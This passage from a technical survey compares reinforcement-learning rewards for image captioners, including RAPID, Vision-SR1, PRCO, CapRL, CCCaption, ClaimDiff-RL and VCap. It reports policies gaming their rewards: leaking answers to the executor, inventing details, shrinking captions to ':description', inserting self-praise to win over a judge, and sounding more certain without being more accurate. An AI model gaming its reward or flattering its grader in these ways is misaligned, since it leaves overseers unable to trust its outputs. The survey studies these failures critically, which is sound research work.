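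Five outputs in 400 are too few to have much effect on training. But a disguised solution earns a reward of 1 while a plain one earns 0.9, so longer training could make the disguise more common. The audit doesn't show how often the valid captions leaked an answer, because it counted captions with solutions as valid, and the 95% figure has the same limitation.

The paper's examples include both kinds of caption. In one, the question is what percentage of pupils are in Grade 2, and the trained policy lists the number of pupils in each of the five grades, leaving the executor to calculate the percentage. In another, the question is whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. The trained policy lists the connections and then concludes that the graphs are not isomorphic. The untrained policy also states this conclusion, so VPO didn't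 introduce the leak, but its reward did not discourage it.

### Choosing RAPID's executor

Gou and colleagues trained the captioner with three different executors, of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the weakest reasoner and Qwen3-8B the strongest. After training, Qwen3-8B answered the benchmark questions regardless of which executor had supplied the reward.

| Executor during training | 3B policy | 7B policy |
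|---|---|---|
| None (no VPO) | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| R1-Distilled-7B | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1 | 51.3 |

Qwen3-8B, the strongest executor, gave the smallest improvement, even though it also read the captions in the test. Gou and colleagues conjecture that caption length explains this. Qwen3-8B can succeed with short captions, so its reward may favour captions that omit details. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs more help, so its reward may favour very long captions that include solutions, some of them wrong. R1-Distilled-7B would fall between the two.

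Their own follow-up experiment counts against length as the cause. Captions trained with Qwen3-8B averaged 153 tokens, and those trained with R1-Distilled-7B averaged 654. Gou and colleagues retrained with Qwen3-8B and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which a caption's length differed from 650. This costs a 153-token caption about 0.15. The captions grew to 627 tokens on average, but accuracy stayed well below the level reached with R1-Distilled-7B. (These are the runs with duplicated scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

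Longer captions can still omit important details, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B rewards incomplete captions. Qwen3-8B may also often reach the right answer from each of the four captions, though the experiments don't test this. The rewards would then be equal, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

When Gou and colleagues gave the executor the tentative solution along with the caption during training, the 7B policy's average fell to 49.5, one point below the result without VPO. The 3B policy lost less, scoring 47.4 instead of 47.9. If the tentative solution is right, the executor can copy its answer and ignore the caption, so a poor caption gets the same reward as a good one. Any remaining differences in reward are then largely due to chance, and GRPO trains the policy on them.

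The tentative solution is still useful when the finished system answers questions. Nobody is using the answer to grade the caption then, so it doesn't matter whether the caption or the tentative solution helped.

### The policy as its own executor

Vision-SR1 uses the policy as its own executor and runs two passes on each training example. In the first pass, the policy writes a description, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and it receives an answer reward if the answer is correct. In the second, it answers again without the image and receives a visual reward if that answer is correct.

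Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward and weight the two equally. If they added the rewards together first, a right answer with an inadequate description would get the same total as a wrong answer with an adequate one, and the update could not distinguish the two cases.

The paper is unclear about which tokens the visual advantage applies to. Li and colleagues present it as feedback on the description, but their definitions apply it to the tokens of the second pass. Applying it there would train the policy to answer questions from descriptions and improve the descriptions only indirectly.

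Li and colleagues tested the method by removing both the visual reward and the separate advantages. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 52.2 to 50.3 for the 7B model and from 48.8 to 47.6 for the 3B model. Because they removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show which one helped. More than half of the 7B model's drop came from a single benchmark, which tests estimates of number and quantity.

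An outside test was less favourable to Vision-SR1. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared published models on eight reasoning benchmarks. The 7B version of Vision-SR1 averaged 44.9, while a model they trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 45.5. Among the 3B versions, Vision-SR1 scored higher, with 38.8 against 38.0. The models had different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the method's effect, but they give little reason to expect a large advantage from it.

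Training on images can also weaken a model's performance on problems without images. On MATH-500, a set of text-only math problems, the 7B model's score fell from 73.4 to 70.8 after Vision-SR1 and to 68.2 after training on the answer reward alone. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, its score rose from 86.0 to 87.6 after Vision-SR1 but fell slightly, to 85.5, after training on the answer reward alone. The 3B model improved on both sets with either method. Vision-SR1's second pass may have helped, since it gives the policy practice in reasoning from text.

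Visionary-R1 uses a similar reward with a much smaller weight. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, train a 3B policy to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. The language-model part of the policy tries to answer the question from the caption alone. The total reward is

$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\, r_c$$

where r_a is 1 for a right final answer, r_f is 1 for the correct format and r_c is 1 if the caption was enough to answer the question.

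On four benchmarks, asking the model for a caption raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over ordinary GRPO, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model write a caption. When Li and colleagues ran Visionary-R1 on their own seven benchmarks, it averaged 33.9, below the untrained model's 35.5.

### Saving compute by sharing the model

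Sharing the model adds little to training time. Li and colleagues report that 20 training steps for a 7B model on eight processors took about 13 hours with Vision-SR1, 24% longer than the 10.5 hours with ordinary GRPO.

A separate executor is also affordable at this scale. RAPID's caption training for the 7B policy took about 16 hours on 16 processors and cost an estimated $146.

When one model both writes and reads the description, the reader may fill gaps with the same guesses the writer made. For example, a policy that assumes fire engines are red can leave out the colour and still earn the visual reward. A separate executor might make the same guess, but a copy of the policy is especially likely to.

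Miao and colleagues found an advantage in using the same policy to write the caption and then answer the question from it. In their system, PRCO, the 7B model averaged 49.6 with this shared reader and 48.2 when a frozen copy of the starting model graded the captions instead. They suggest that a reader that changes along with the writer gives the writer feedback better suited to its current stage of training. However, PRCO's reader also receives the image after the first 40 steps, so its success tests the caption less directly than in Vision-SR1.

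### What prevents answer leakage

Safeguards against leakage vary widely. The comparison below includes MoCA, a system that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, train to alternate between passages of observation and reasoning. A text-only model with 14 billion parameters tries to answer the question from MoCA's observations alone. The last column shows the executor-based reward for a description that gives away the right answer when the executor copies it.

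| System | Executor | Safeguard | Reward for a leaked right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID | Separate model | Instruction not to answer, and a penalty if there is no caption | 1 with a caption, 0.9 without |
| MoCA | Separate model | Instruction to record only observations, and a length limit | 1 |
| Vision-SR1 | The policy | None | 1 |
| Visionary-R1 | The policy's language-model part | Instruction to reject captions containing answers or reasoning | 0 if rejected, otherwise 0.1 |
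| PRCO | The policy | Instruction not to answer, and a separate leakage checker | 0 if detected, otherwise up to 1 |

Vision-SR1's prompt asks for a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer, and nothing in it forbids stating that answer. Li and colleagues do measure what they call the language shortcut rate, the share of outputs in which the final answer is right but another model cannot reach it from the description. This measure cannot detect leakage, because a description that states the answer passes. For the 7B model, the published rates for the seven benchmarks average 8.7% both with and without the visual reward. (The paper gives the averages as 9.8% and 10.1%, which don't match its individual rates.)

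Visionary-R1's executor is instructed to reply "Hacking Sample" if a caption contains an answer, an explanation or words such as "therefore". A caption flagged this way loses its 0.1 reward, but the output still earns the reward for a correct final answer. Xia and colleagues don't report how often this filter works.

In another experiment, the policy did misuse the caption. With a low, fixed KL penalty of 0.008, it put a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. A fixed penalty of 0.04 led to long, meaningless outputs instead. Starting at 0.04 and gradually lowering the penalty to zero largely avoided both problems. Under this schedule, the penalty is below 0.008 for about the last 30% of training, so a strong penalty early on seems to be what matters.

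One of MoCA's published examples clearly leaks the answer. The question is which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The observation passage lists three of them as present and then includes the words "AWS is the correct answer to the user's request", so the executor has nothing left to work out.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the executor's verdicts with those of human annotators on 979 outputs, and the two agreed 86% of the time. But the annotators judged whether the text contained enough information to deduce the answer, and a leaked answer would meet that test too. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence about leakage.

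Even so, MoCA's observation reward seems to have helped. Adding it to the answer reward raised the score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, from 79.7 to 83.1. So a reward can improve perception even when nothing reliably prevents leaks.

PRCO has the strictest safeguard. A separate VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, reads the question and the caption and decides whether the caption gives away the answer. The caption's reward is

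$$r = (1 - \text{leak}) \times \text{average accuracy of the answers}$$

where leak is 1 if the checker finds a leaked answer and 0 otherwise. The policy normally writes eight answers for each caption. A leaked answer that makes all eight correct still earns 0, the same as a caption that leads to eight wrong answers.

Without the checker, PRCO's average fell from 49.6 to 48.7. WeMath accounted for about 80% of that loss, and the model scored higher without the checker on two of the other seven benchmarks. Miao and colleagues don't report how many leaks the checker missed or how many legitimate captions it rejected. False alarms also matter more in some tasks than in others. In most geometry problems, the policy can describe the diagram without giving the solution, but a strict checker could penalise an accurate description of a clock for stating the time.

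## False details, omissions and length that the questions do not check

A caption that leaks no answers can still contain many errors, because the executor's score depends only on the parts of the caption relevant to its questions. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a yellow apron weighing tomatoes at a market stall. A dog sleeps under the table, and a chalk sign gives the price as £2 a kilo. The four questions are what colour the apron is, what the woman is weighing, what price is on the sign and which animal is under the table.

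One caption gives only these four facts. Another gives the same facts and adds a bicycle, a stack of crates and a boy with a balloon, none of which is in the photograph. The executor answers every question correctly from either caption, so both earn a reward of 1. A third caption gives the four facts and correctly adds that the woman has a bandage on her left hand, and it also earns 1. If a GRPO group contains only captions like these, every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't discourage inventing objects or encourage mentioning the bandage.

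In other groups, the update can reinforce invented objects. Suppose the policy writes two short, accurate captions that omit the price and two long ones that include the price and some invented objects. The rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. The long captions get an advantage of 0.87, and so do the invented objects in them. False details can therefore become more common, even though no question rewards them, if they tend to appear in captions that answer more questions.

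### Which facts the questions cover

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VCap* that the choice of questions limits this kind of reward in two ways. A model that writes questions about an image tends to pick facts that stand out and are easy to ask about, and to miss rare details, fine details and relations between objects, so the reward does little to make captions include them. A false claim also does not lower the reward if no question touches on it, so the captioner can drift towards such errors.

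A few questions can easily miss a caption's errors. Suppose a caption could be wrong about 100 things in a photograph, and five questions test five of them, chosen at random. If the caption is wrong about three things, the chance that the questions miss all three is 95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98, or 86%. The chance is higher if the questions concentrate on the main objects and the errors are in the background.

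Lu and colleagues don't measure which facts CapRL's questions cover, but an experiment with line charts shows how a captioner trained with narrow questions can omit a chart's values. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe charts, using a reward modelled on CapRL's. A VLM wrote the questions, and only 28% of them passed a check against the numbers behind the charts. Most of those were about which interval contained the highest or lowest value. In one published example, the trained captioner's description mentions 21 points in time but gives no values.

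Zhang and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the described data from four candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.0% before training to 44.8% after on one benchmark, and from 75.1% to 59.9% on another. CapRL's questions about images are more varied, so the gaps in its captions are probably less extreme.

### When a false detail lowers the reward

A false detail lowers the reward if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a question asked how many people are at the market stall, the invented boy could lead the executor to answer two instead of one. Many different false details could make the answer to a counting question wrong, whereas only a false claim about the apron is likely to affect the answer to a question about its colour.

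The reward that Zhang and colleagues propose depends on false details misleading the executor. The executor receives the caption and four sets of numbers, and must pick the set that the caption describes. The three wrong sets come from real data with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum. A false value in the caption can match one of these sets and lead the executor to pick it.

When Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong sets at random instead of using close alternatives, the executor succeeded more often during training, but the captions were worse. A rough statement of the overall level was enough to identify the right set. Close alternatives make the check stricter, but the executor may still make the same choice when a caption includes a false value that fits none of the four sets. Zhang and colleagues caution that their reward does not guarantee that every statement in a caption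 is correct.

Even a question that tests a detail directly can encourage false claims about it. Suppose the price on the chalk sign is blurred, and the policy's best reading has a 40% chance of being right. If the caption states that price, the executor answers correctly 40% of the time. If the caption omits the price, CapRL's executor should choose the option "Can not answer based on the caption", which scores 0. A wrong answer also scores 0, so guessing can raise the policy's reward but cannot lower it. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would average −0.2, and omitting the price would be better.

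### Comparing captioners with their starting models

CapMAS, an evaluation of long captions, scores how much of a caption is true (factuality) separately from how much of the image it covers (coverage). *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) describes a version with 400 images, in which GPT-4o does the scoring. Lu and colleagues report that CapRL's captions were less accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's, with a factuality score of 63.76 compared with 76.25. But CapRL's captions led to more right answers in their Prism evaluation, where CapRL averaged 66.56 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 64.65.

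The gap in factuality does not show that CapRL's reward caused the errors. Lu and colleagues don't say which CapRL model they tested, but CapRL-3B started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an older and smaller model than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-VL-3B may have made just as many false claims before CapRL training, but Lu and colleagues give no score for it.

Two other papers do compare captioners with their starting models. Xing and colleagues applied CapMAS's measures to images from another benchmark, HAT. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, split captions into claims and had a VLM check each one against the image, and they measured completeness with Prism.

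The table also includes Xing and colleagues' results for CapRL++ on two video benchmarks, Dream-1K and CaReBench. For these benchmarks, correctness is precision, the share of a caption's claims that the scoring model accepts, and completeness is recall, the share of the reference's content that the caption includes. The measures differ between rows, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Starting model | Correctness before and after | Completeness before and after |
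|---|---|---|---|
| HAT images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.3 → 80.5 | 59.3 → 73.7 |
| Tang and colleagues' image sets | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.8 → 66.9 | 45.8 → 51.1 |
| Dream-1K videos | Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.4 → 82.3 | 33.4 → 45.4 |
| CaReBench videos, actions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 81.5 → 70.5 | 23.9 → 40.6 |
| CaReBench videos, objects | Qwen3-VL-4B | 80.3 → 70.6 | 29.9 → 54.8 |

On images, correctness fell by less than a point on average in Tang and colleagues' test and rose on two of the nine image sets, though they call the drop a significant increase in hallucination. Most of CapRL's low factuality score on CapMAS may therefore come from its starting model.

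However, the number of errors can grow even when the percentage of true claims stays the same. If 80% of the claims are true, a caption with 20 claims contains four false ones, and a caption with 40 claims contains eight. Coverage scores don't show this increase either. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that using coverage to measure hallucination would favor wordy models, because they mention more of the objects on any list.

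The video results are more worrying because precision fell by 7 to 11 points. Xing and colleagues attribute this partly to occasional hallucinations in longer captions and partly to details that are correct but missing from the references. Gaps in the references are a weaker explanation for Dream-1K, where precision fell by 7.1 points even though Xing and colleagues used denser references and relaxed the scoring for plausible details that the original references lacked.

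The amount of training may also matter. Tang and colleagues plot a training run in which the reward kept rising while the captions' correctness fell markedly in the later stages. Testing only one checkpoint can miss this decline.

### CapRL++'s length term

With a reward for answer accuracy alone, another sentence may answer another question and has no direct cost. CapRL++ therefore adds a term that depends on the length L of the caption in tokens:

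$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le 2048 \\ 1 - \dfrac{L - 2048}{3072 - 2048} & \text{if } 2048 < L \le 3072 \\ 0 & \text{if } L > 3072 \end{cases}$$

A caption of 2,560 tokens, halfway between the two thresholds, gets 0.5.

Without the term, captions grew during training until more than 30% were cut off for being too long. With it, their length stabilized, and generating captions for training was about 9% faster. Scores on several video benchmarks were comparable with and without the term, so the extra text contained little that helped the executor.

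The length term does not discourage false details in captions of ordinary length. Every caption of up to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) gets a value of 1, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The market-stall captions are far below this limit, so the one with three invented objects still gets the same reward as the accurate one. Above the limit, cutting a true sentence raises the reward as much as cutting a false one of the same length. The drops in video precision also occurred with the length term in place.

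### CCCaption's separate reward for correctness

Tang and colleagues add a direct check on what the caption claims. Their policy starts as Qwen3-VL-2B, and its reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{comp}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{corr}}$$

The completeness reward, R_comp, is the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers correctly from the caption, with five questions per step. The correctness reward, R_corr, is the average of scores from a judge, Qwen3-VL-2B. A model splits the caption into at most five smaller claims, and the judge compares each claim with the image and scores it from 0 to 1.

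The questions came from four VLMs so that they would cover more of each image. The training set has about 44,000 images, with an average of ten questions each. A program replaced questions until the set was diverse enough, as measured by the variance of the similarities between pairs of questions.

The variance in similarity between pairs of questions is a poor measure of coverage. Ten questions about ten unrelated things could all be equally dissimilar, giving a variance near zero. Five copies of one question and five of an unrelated one would give a variance of about 0.25, above the threshold of 0.1. Tang and colleagues also asked each model for questions that didn't overlap, which should prevent the worst cases.

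On four Prism benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 43.3. Training with questions from one VLM raised the average to 44.1, and training with the full set of questions from four VLMs raised it to 45.9. With only 8,000 images, the questions from four VLMs gave 44.3, so the amount of data may explain much of the improvement.

The program also samples questions more often when the captions' results on them vary, because a question doesn't help GRPO distinguish between the captions in a group if they all lead to the right answer. This makes training more efficient, but the questions still cover the same facts.

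Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives correctness 95% of the weight. A caption with the answers to all five questions and a correctness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.905, while a vague caption with none of the answers and a correctness score of 0.96 gets 0.912. Completeness can still determine which caption gets the higher reward when their correctness scores are nearly equal. This may happen often, since they justify the setting by saying that hallucinations are sparse.

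They tested each reward separately on images from ChartQA and from OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

| Training reward | ChartQA, Prism | ChartQA, correctness | OCRBench, Prism | OCRBench, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

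The harm from using only one reward is clearest on OCRBench, where training on correctness alone lowered the Prism score by almost ten points. A captioner can avoid false claims by leaving out text that it might misread. On ChartQA, either reward alone improved both scores. Training on completeness alone also lowered the OCRBench Prism score, which is odd for a reward based on answering questions, so some of these differences may be noise.

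*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares captions with references claim by claim, and its results also depended on how the reward treated false claims and omissions. One version of the reward mainly kept omissions low, while another steadily reduced hallucinations.

CCCaption's average correctness score across all nine image sets rose from 70.19 to 70.57. More than half of that gain came from ChartQA, and the score fell on two other sets. The average Prism score rose from 50.1 to 52.8. Tang and colleagues therefore show that captions can become more complete without becoming less accurate, but they give little evidence that the correctness reward removes many hallucinations.

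The limit of five claims may be one reason. If a caption makes 40 claims, three of them false, and the judge checks five at random, it checks none of the false ones 66% of the time. The judge is also the model that the policy started from, so they are likely to make similar mistakes about images. If both misread a shadow under the market stall as a cat, a caption that mentions the cat can pass the check.

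## Judges that grade the caption itself

Tang and colleagues' judge checks a caption's claims one at a time. A simpler design shows the judge the image and the whole caption and asks for an overall score. In principle, that score can reflect false details, omissions and padding, which an executor's questions often miss. But it can also reflect the judge's own preferences, and training then moves the policy towards them.

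### Two judges with opposite preferences

Xing and colleagues trained two captioners from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to compare with CapRL, each on overall scores from a different judge. One judge was UnifiedReward-2.0, a 3-billion-parameter model built to supply rewards, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. Both judges received almost the same instruction, to rate from 1 to 5 how fully the caption covers the image, how well it details each object and how accurate it is.

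With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captions shrank until the policy wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions filled with long passages barely related to the image. The table gives their Prism scores.

| Captioner | Average of 11 | ChartQA | InfoVQA | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
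| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.3 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |

The UnifiedReward scores probably come from a checkpoint saved before the final collapse, because the paper's sample caption from this captioner is a full paragraph about a chart. The average also understates the damage, because it combines drops of 10.7 points on ChartQA and 6.6 on InfoVQA with gains on all three math benchmarks, where the result depends less on how much of the image the caption reports.

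Xing and colleagues attribute the short captions to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many captions from datasets for image generators. Those captions tend to be short and to name only the main objects. Xing and colleagues didn't test this explanation by having the judge grade long and short captions of the same images, so it remains a conjecture. The instruction probably isn't the cause, because it asked for full coverage and was nearly the same for both judges.

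Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a slight preference for short captions can have a large effect. If the judge gives two short captions a 4 and two equally accurate longer ones a 3, the advantages are the same as if the grades were 5 and 1. The captions can keep shrinking until they are all ":description". They then all get the same grade, so the reward can no longer make them longer.

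The Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge had the opposite preference. In one example, the trained policy's caption for a bar chart of survey results gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64, while the chart shows 92%. Several paragraphs of self-praise follow, including the claim that the description is "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". A judge that doesn't check the figures may accept such praise as accurate.

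The first run fits Xing and colleagues' conclusion that rewards from VLM judges are "fundamentally unreliable", but in the second, training on the judge's scores did make the captions more useful to the answering model. The second captioner beat the untrained model on 10 of the 11 benchmarks, and its average rose by 2.6 points, almost a third of CapRL's 8.4-point gain.

That gain doesn't show that the judge could recognise a good caption, because a simple preference for length could have produced it. A policy that writes more will usually include more facts from the image, and Prism does not penalise padding or false statements unless they change an answer. In the 2026 version of the paper, Xing and colleagues reported the same two runs but concluded only that such rewards "can be unreliable in practice". This conclusion fits the evidence better, because both judges were small models that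 gave a single score without seeing a reference caption.

### Overall scores from a stronger judge

A stronger judge does not necessarily solve the problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes two runs in which Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a much larger model, gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10. The policy was Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, after supervised training on long captions written by Gemini. In one run, the judge also saw a reference caption by Gemini. To prevent several exploits, the judge was instructed not to reward length or flowery style and to penalise vague wording when the image is clear.

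The captions still became much shorter, while the reward rose quickly. Hallucinations fell, but omissions increased, especially when the judge had no reference. On CAPability, a benchmark for detailed captions, the average score fell from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 67.9 with the reference and 65.8 without it. The score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 with the reference and 31.1 without it.

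The instruction to penalise hallucinations more than omissions may have contributed to this caution. Omissions are also harder for the judge to notice. It can spot a false claim by comparing the caption with the image, but to spot an omission, it has to identify something that the caption could have mentioned.

A separate test supports this explanation. Gemini checked the same captions of 160 images with and without a human-written reference. It found 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the reference, but only 0.44 and 0.97 without it. Part of the difference in missing facts may come from the instructions, since only the version without a reference told Gemini to ignore minor background details. Still, if a judge overlooks many omissions, a policy can raise its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong.

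### Scoring the differences between two captions

ClaimDiff-RL's own reward gives omissions an explicit cost. The judge receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption by Gemini, and then works through three steps:

1. It lists concrete differences between the two captions.
2. It checks each difference against the image, so the reference can be wrong too.
3. It records any error in either caption and rates its severity as 1 for a matter of style, 2 for a missing or incomplete detail, or 3 for a false claim.

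A program then computes the reward. By default, errors of severity 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If E is the total weight of the policy's errors, E_ref is the total for the reference and D is the number of differences, the relative version of the reward is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{E - E_{\text{ref}}}{1.6\,D}$$

with the last fraction limited to the range from −1 to 1. A caption scores above 0.5 if its errors weigh less than the reference's.

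In the photograph of the market stall, the sign says £2, a dog sleeps under the table and the woman has a bandage on her hand. The policy's caption gives the price as £3, mentions the bandage and omits the dog. The reference gives the right price and mentions the dog but omits the bandage. The captions therefore differ on three points. The policy's two errors have a total weight of 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85 and the reference's one error has a weight of 1.25, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/4.8, or 0.33.

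Suppose the two captions are otherwise equally good, and the policy's best guess about a detail may be wrong. If the reference mentions the detail, omitting it lowers the score by 1.25 and getting it wrong lowers the score by 1.6. Stating the guess therefore gives a higher expected score than omitting the detail if the guess has more than a 22% chance of being right. If the reference doesn't mention the detail, omitting it has no effect, a true claim raises the score by 1.25 because the reference left it out, and a false claim lowers the score by 1.6, so the guess needs more than a 56% chance of being right.

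This reward keeps silence from being the safest choice, but it can encourage guesses that are usually wrong. Giving severe errors more weight reduces the incentive to guess, and the measured results were consistent with this.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

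With equal weights, a false claim lowers the score no more than an omission does, so the model does better to guess at a detail in the reference than to leave it out. Which of the three settings is best depends on how the captions will be used. Someone who uses captions to search a photo library may prefer the first, while a blind reader who can't check the image may prefer the last.

An actor-only version of the reward counts only the policy's errors and equals 1 − E/(1.6D). The market-stall caption would score 0.41. This version gives no direct credit for details that the reference missed, and it produced more cautious captions. On CAPability, the policy averaged 69.5 before reinforcement learning, 71.5 after training with the relative reward, and 69.3 after training with the actor-only reward.

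ClaimDiff-RL also closes two loopholes. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, because a short, vague caption may give the judge nothing to dispute. A program also counts hedging phrases such as "possibly" and "might be". It allows one for every 90 words and lowers the reward by about 10% for each one beyond that. The penalty cut the rate of these phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, but hallucinations fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, so the policy mostly learned to sound more certain.

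The counts of hallucinations and missing facts come from Gemini, which also supplied the training rewards and the reference captions. When human experts checked about 300 of its labels, they found 87% correct. But the correlation between Gemini's hallucination counts and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.65 for captions generated before reinforcement learning to 0.45 for those generated after training with the relative reward.

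*ClaimDiff-RL* attributes this drop to the remaining errors, which are subtler and harder to judge. The drop would also occur if the policy had learned to avoid the errors Gemini detects but kept making the ones it misses. The gains on CAPability are better evidence of real improvement because the benchmark was not part of the reward. However, they apply only to a short training run, since all the comparisons use checkpoints from step 200, after which performance declined.

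### VCap's three scores

Lu and colleagues also give the judge the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption, but their judge returns three scores from 0 to 10. VCap's policy starts as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and trains on about 29,000 images.

The judge uses the reference to choose which facts to check, and relies on the image when the reference and the caption disagree. If the reference mentions a dog that the policy's caption omits, the judge looks for the dog in the image before counting an omission. If the reference gives a price as £2 and the caption gives £3, the judge checks the sign in the image. A mistake in the reference should therefore not lower the score of an accurate caption.

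The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for correctness, completeness and text quality:

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

A caption with scores of 8, 6 and 9 gets 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.73. Text quality, which covers fluency and repetition, can contribute at most 0.1. For this score, the judge is also instructed to mark down remarks such as "all elements have been described". This addresses the self-praise that appeared when Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge.

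Such a small weight does little to discourage length. In a human evaluation, VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4's. One published example shows a flowering tree in front of a building and three people walking past. The starting model's caption is four paragraphs long. After two rounds of training, the caption adds details such as vents near the roofline, but also several sentences about the scene's mood and the passing of time. It seems to count one of the three pedestrians twice.

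### The probability model behind VCap

Lu and colleagues use a simple probability model to argue that a weak reference can train a captioner that is better than the reference. In this model, an image consists of N facts. The reference states m of them, chosen at random, and the policy's caption gets c facts right and e facts wrong. An error counts only if the reference mentions that fact.

The completeness factor is the probability that the caption correctly covers every fact in the reference:

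$$P_{\text{comp}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

The correctness factor is the probability that none of the caption's errors concerns a fact in the reference:

$$P_{\text{corr}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

Suppose an image has 20 facts and the reference states 3. The caption gets 15 right and 2 wrong. The first reference fact is among the 15 with probability 15/20. If it is, the second is among the remaining 14 with probability 14/19, and the third follows with probability 13/18. The completeness factor is

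$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \times \frac{13}{18} \approx 0.40$$

For correctness, the first error avoids the three reference facts with probability 17/20, and the second with probability 16/19:

$$\frac{17}{20} \times \frac{16}{19} \approx 0.72$$

So there is a 72% chance that neither error is noticed. Even so, covering a sixteenth fact raises the completeness factor to 0.49, and correcting one of the errors raises the correctness factor to 0.85. Both factors reach 1 only when the caption covers all 20 facts without error, even though the reference states just three. A score for similarity to the reference would instead be highest for a caption that repeats those three facts.

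A longer reference makes the test stricter without changing which caption is best. With 10 facts in the reference, the correctness factor for the same caption falls to 0.24 and the completeness factor to about 0.02. Lu and colleagues use this result to justify a second round of training, which restarts from the original model and uses captions from the first trained policy as references because those captions cover more facts.

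The judge is instructed to give one overall rating for correctness and another for completeness, using the reference as an aid. It does not calculate these probabilities, so the probabilistic model is an idealised account of the reward. In practice, the judge can give partial credit, and it can penalise an error that the reference doesn't cover if it detects the error on its own.

### References from the untrained policy

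The argument depends on the reference being a random sample of the image's facts. But the first references came from the untrained policy, and a model that describes an image twice tends to mention the same prominent things both times, so the reference is likely to contain facts the policy already covers.

Suppose 12 of the 20 facts are prominent and 8 are in the background. The policy's caption covers all 12 prominent facts and 3 background facts, and both of its errors are about the background, so it again has 15 facts right and 2 wrong. If the reference's three facts are all prominent, the caption is certain to cover them and gets none of them wrong. Both factors are then 1 instead of 0.40 and 0.72, and adding background facts or correcting the errors would no longer raise either one.

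Lu and colleagues criticise question-based rewards for favouring facts that stand out, and a reference caption can have the same bias. It can also contain the same mistakes as the policy's caption. If both captions wrongly give a price as £3, there is no disagreement to check against the image.

The model also leaves out invented objects, because it treats every error as a wrong statement about one of the image's real facts. A caption that adds a boy with a balloon to the market stall gets none of those facts wrong. A reference that never mentions a boy doesn't contradict the caption either, so the judge has to notice without the reference's help that the boy isn't there.

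### What the reference and the image contribute

Despite these weaknesses, training with VCap improved the captions' factuality and coverage on CapMAS and their precision and recall on DecapBench, a similar benchmark. Lu and colleagues also repeated the first round with parts of the reward removed.

| Training | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
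| Full reward, first round | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| Full reward, second round | 86.42 | 74.18 | 86.42 | 60.92 |
| First round, judge sees no reference | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| First round, judge sees no image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |
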